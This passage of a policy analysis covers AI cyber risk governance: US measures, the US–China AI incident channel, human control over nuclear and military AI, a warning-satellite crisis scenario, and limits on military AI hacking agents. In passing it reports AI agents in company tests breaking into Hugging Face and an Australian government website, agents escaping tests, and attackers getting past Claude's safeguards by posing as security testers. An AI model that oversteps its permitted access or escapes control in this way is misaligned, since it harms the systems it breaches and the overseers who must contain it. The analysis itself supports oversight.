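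AISI and CAISI both test models by agreement with their developers, but AISI publishes many of its results. Its report on Zero Energy disclosed the setup error and the lack of defenders as well as the models' success, so British organisations could judge how worried to be. The NSA's tests are classified, so American companies cannot use them to make the same judgement.

Britain has been weaker at learning about AI incidents. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience warned that the government lacked an effective system for collecting reports of them. Without one, ministers may not know when to use their emergency powers.

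### What would have mattered in the reported cases

| American measure | Who must comply | Status in early December 2026 | Most relevant case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access to new models | Nobody; companies may take part | Final, but unpublished when last reported | The 2025 campaign that used Claude |
| Export controls on Mythos and Fable | Anthropic | Lifted on 30 June | None |
| Supply-chain designation | The Pentagon and its contractors | One designation in force, one struck down | None |
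| Orders to strengthen networks | Federal agencies | In force | The breaches of November 2026 |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Agencies must run it; companies may join | Ordered in June | The NSANet outage |

The most heated arguments have been about measures that would have made little difference to the known cases. Nobody has reported that an AI company sabotaged a government's model. Export controls on American models would not have stopped the typical ARTEX user, who ran a Chinese model. They would also have done little against the 2025 attackers, because Anthropic already barred customers in China, and people who lied about being security testers would presumably have lied about their nationality too. A government test before release might have revealed how easily such a lie got past Claude's safeguards, though Anthropic would still have had to fix them.

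Ordinary defences would have helped more. ARTEX relies on known techniques and works best against unmonitored systems, so prompt patching and good monitoring would probably have stopped some of the intruders. Segmentation would have limited how far the rest could go. Agencies had received this advice for years before AI agents existed, which suggests that they lacked money and attention more than knowledge of what to do.

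The clearinghouse is the part of the order most relevant to NSANet. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz each found the PHP flaws, and a coordinator who knew this early could have warned agencies with old systems to start preparing. But the order does not require anyone to test patches on such systems first. Other parts of the order could add to agencies' work, because giving powerful models to more defenders will uncover more flaws to repair. That is still worthwhile if attackers would have found the same flaws and agencies have the staff to keep up.

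None of the American measures deals well with agents that misbehave inside a company. The early-access programme is designed for planned releases, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face and the Australian health website were running in OpenAI's own tests. Requiring companies to report such incidents quickly would be more useful. If the law had set a deadline of a few days, the Australian government might have heard about its breach weeks earlier.

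## What have governments agreed with one another?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel to tell each other about AI incidents. Two months later, according to the US Treasury Secretary, their presidents agreed that AI should not carry out major military operations on its own. Neither government has published rules for keeping these promises, and by early December neither had announced that the channel was working. No treaty forbids cyberattacks on nuclear command systems.

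### Human control over nuclear weapons

The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on President Biden's National Security Council, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Britain and France made similar commitments later that year. American officials then spent about two years seeking a similar promise from China.

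They got a shorter version in November 2024, when Biden met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Both governments affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*, a Vietnamese report. Vaddi considered it a win to get "the same sentence on two readouts" but would not call it an agreement.

The 2024 statement is narrower than the American promise because it leaves out the information leaders rely on. A president who ordered a strike because of an AI's false warning would not violate the statement. Chris McGuire, another former American official, complained in the same interview that people often mistake such promises for a ban on AI anywhere in nuclear command. He expects AI to be hugely useful for early warning. Vaddi added that it is hard to know whether either country is complying, because armed forces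 hide how they use AI.

In November 2025, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it the next month. It urged nuclear-armed states to keep command systems that use AI under human control and to publish policies that say so. The United States and Russia voted against it. The United States had already promised much the same thing, but it probably did not want the Assembly to set rules for secret systems or discourage uses of AI that it thought would improve warning of attacks. Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, even on the countries that vote for them.

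### The September agreements

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and afterwards each government published a list of what they had agreed on.

The Chinese and US lists of what the two governments agreed nearly match on AI. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, announces a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses almost the same words but writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI".

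Neither the US nor China defined an incident or said who would answer a message sent through the channel, or how fast. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later described the channel as a direct way for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents. He said the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

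EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the channel would cover serious incidents involving each country's own models. If so, the United States could use it to warn China that an American company's agent had escaped, but the channel might not cover an attack by an AI that nobody had identified. That would be a serious gap, because governments most need to talk when they do not know whose AI is involved.

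China's list also includes a promise by the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum may matter more than the AI channel if a warning system fails, because armed forces run those systems and control the missiles. But the Chinese statement gives no details, and China's official account of the next summit does not mention the memorandum.

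### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, China. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he described the agreement in two ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no major military operation should begin without a human. The first version would cover an AI that disables a single radar, but that might not count as a major operation under the second.

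According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes the understanding on human control of military AI. China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, but it does not mention military operations. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI when he got home but gave no details. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

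A government could therefore honour the understanding while doing much of what worries its rival. Under the US Army's plans for AI agents that attack enemy networks, human involvement could end once a person approves an operation, leaving the agent to choose its route and some of its targets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

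Trump and Xi also met Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen. The three agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Russia, which has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, is not part of the AI channel.

| Promise | Public source for the wording | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
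|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use (2024) | Both governments | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No published way to check it |
| AI incident channel (September 2026) | Both governments | AI incidents, undefined | Neither side has announced that it is working |
| Military crisis memorandum (September 2026) | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Crisis communication and prevention | No signing announced in either side's accounts of Shenzhen cited here |
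| Human involvement in military AI (November 2026) | Bessent's interview | At least the launch of major operations | No written text |

### Using the channel when warning satellites fail

Suppose American and Chinese warships are facing each other near Taiwan when an AI agent breaks into the ground stations that control several American warning satellites. The satellites stop sending data. The Americans can tell that the intruder is an AI but not who sent it, or whether anyone did.

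US leaders most urgently need to know whether missiles are coming, because they may have only minutes to respond. They can take a little longer to find out who hacked the satellites. The US could tell China that an AI has damaged some US military space systems, that it is putting forces on alert as a precaution, and that it has not concluded that China is responsible. It could also ask China to postpone any missile tests and to say whether Chinese systems are having similar trouble.

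American officials would not want to say which satellites had failed or how much the others could still see, because a hostile China would learn where it could launch missiles unnoticed. They would also hide how they had detected the intruder. Their message would therefore be vague, and it would arrive just as American bombers were dispersing. Chinese leaders might suspect that the Americans had invented the incident as an excuse for the alert, or were trying to get information about Chinese hackers.

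China could deny responsibility, search its AI companies' records for the account behind the attack, and share anything that might help stop the agent. It would probably not reveal what its spies had seen inside American networks, even if they had seen the intruder, because that would expose their access. The Chinese officials on the line might also deny a secret operation by their own armed forces because they didn't know about it.

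A Chinese denial should barely change American minds, since a guilty government would deny the attack too. Suppose the Americans think there is a 40 percent chance that China is responsible (the numbers here are invented). If an innocent China would certainly deny it and a guilty one would deny it 95 percent of the time, a denial lowers their estimate only to 39 percent.

Useful help would be much stronger evidence. If there were a 40 percent chance that an innocent China would provide records that check out, and only a 5 percent chance that a guilty one would, receiving such records would lower the probability of guilt to about 8 percent. Receiving none would raise it to about 51 percent, so an innocent government that kept its records secret for ordinary reasons would look guiltier than before.

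The United States could also ask China to keep its mobile missile launchers parked in their bases, where American imaging satellites could see them. A government about to fire those missiles would be reluctant to leave them in plain view, although seeing them there would not show who had hacked the warning satellites. China might refuse for fear of an American strike, because launchers in known positions are easier to destroy. The United States could make the request easier to accept by keeping some of its own bombers on the ground.

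In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems or related communications, if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar agreement between the United States and China would be more useful in this case than a channel for "AI incidents", because the Americans could report the interference before they knew whether an AI had caused it.

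### Keeping the line open

The channel would be useless if the same AI had disabled it, so it should share as little as possible with the networks that might fail and have more than one route. The first Washington–Moscow hotline, opened in 1963, sent written messages over a cable, with a radio link as a backup. The two governments later added satellite links. Written messages gave translators time to work and reduced the risk of mishearing. Today such messages would also need strong authentication, since an AI inside the network could send a convincing fake that appeared to come from the other government.

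The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, has a project called CATALINK to build a resilient communications system for preventing conflict. Three of the institute's specialists, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking to each other before they face an AI crisis.

A working communication line between governments doesn't help if nobody answers it. After an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The cause was political in both cases, so better equipment would not have helped. Regular test messages and reports of minor incidents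 might help, because officials could then answer a call without seeming to make a concession.

### A ban on hacking nuclear command systems

Some specialists want governments to go further and keep their hackers out of nuclear command systems altogether. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, proposed in 2014 that nuclear powers agree not to intrude into one another's systems. James Acton has since argued for a similar agreement. Such an agreement would protect the systems leaders most fear losing and make a rival less likely to mistake spying for preparation for an attack.

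Critics usually object that nobody could verify such a promise. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but inspectors could check for hacking only by examining the other country's secret networks, which no government would allow. Supporters reply that inspectors are unnecessary because each country can search its own networks for intruders. Knowing that its hackers might be caught would give a government another reason to keep its promise.

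AI strengthens this reply by helping defenders find hidden intruders, but weakens it by helping attackers imitate another country's hackers. Someone who wanted to wreck the agreement could break into an American command system and plant evidence pointing to China.

Entanglement would also make it hard to decide what the ban covers. If it protected satellites that carry both nuclear and conventional messages, China would have to leave them alone even while the United States used them to direct ships against its navy. Excluding those satellites would leave out some of the targets that are most dangerous to attack. An enemy could also use a complete list of protected systems to choose its targets. The two sides could start with a few systems that each already knows about, such as warning satellites and their main ground stations.

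Governments would also have to decide whether to ban spying. A ban only on disabling systems would let both sides keep looking for signs of a coming attack, but defenders might still mistake spying for sabotage. A ban on all intrusions would avoid that confusion, but both sides would lose intelligence they value, so they are less likely to accept or obey it.

A narrow promise not to disable warning systems still seems worthwhile. It would give each government a reason to order its AI agents to stay out of those systems, which would reduce the danger of an accident even if neither side fully trusted the other. Either government could also give that order now, without an agreement.

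### Limits on military AI cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar warn that states could lose control of military AI agents, but they do not think a ban would work. Hacking tools are cheap, easy to deny and especially useful to small countries, so many governments would want to keep them. Inspection would be even harder than for most weapons. A hacking tool often relies on a flaw that the target country does not know about, and showing the tool to that country's inspectors would let it fix the flaw.

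Software also spreads in ways that nuclear material does not. In 2016 and 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and criminals and other governments soon used them. Dubber and Lazar expect that criminals and reckless states would ignore a ban, while defenders might relax because of it. They would rather have governments keep such agents from leaking, refuse to give them to proxy groups, and invest in defences. They also want researchers to think carefully before publishing models that can hack on their own, since someone might rebuild a military agent from the model alone.

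The history of biological weapons supports both sides of this argument. The 1972 treaty banning them has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it by running an enormous programme. Yet most countries seem to have complied, and the ban made such weapons disgraceful to own. Hacking has no comparable stigma. Governments do it every day, and Trump has openly said that America and China spy on each other.

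Narrower limits might do better because they would appeal to a government's own interests. For example, states could promise that their AI agents would not copy themselves without limit and would stop working after a set time. This would be hard to verify, but an agent released without such limits might return to the networks of the state that released it. States that wanted a "cyber dead hand" would be the hardest to persuade, because such a system has to keep working with nobody in charge.

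### Crisis channels between rivals

Sceptics can point out that the US and China have given up very little. Trump said after the September summit that America was "not going to be putting on brakes" and did not want to open its AI work to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures.

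Each side also doubts the other's motives. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the May summit and found that the governments meant different things by stability. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it very difficult to "take aggressive action together".

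This is a good argument against expecting the two countries to slow down AI together, but a weaker one against a crisis channel, which would require much less of them. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their hotline open through decades of an arms race, and rivals need a hotline more than allies do. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told CBS News that working-level contacts could make stability more durable than personal diplomacy between two leaders.

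On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, called for similar crisis hotlines and incident reporting between the West and China (Wickham, *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger*). According to Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*, such a line could help if a technical fault disrupted essential services in several countries and looked deliberate. The article adds that Washington and Beijing had not said whether their own channel was running.

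So far, the sceptics are right that the channel is mostly a promise. It would become more than that if the two governments named the people who answer it, tested it regularly and used it for a minor incident, such as an agent escaping from a company's test. If the Australian government website that OpenAI's agent got into had been Chinese, the American government could have used the new channel to explain quickly to the right people what had happened, but only if OpenAI had told it first.
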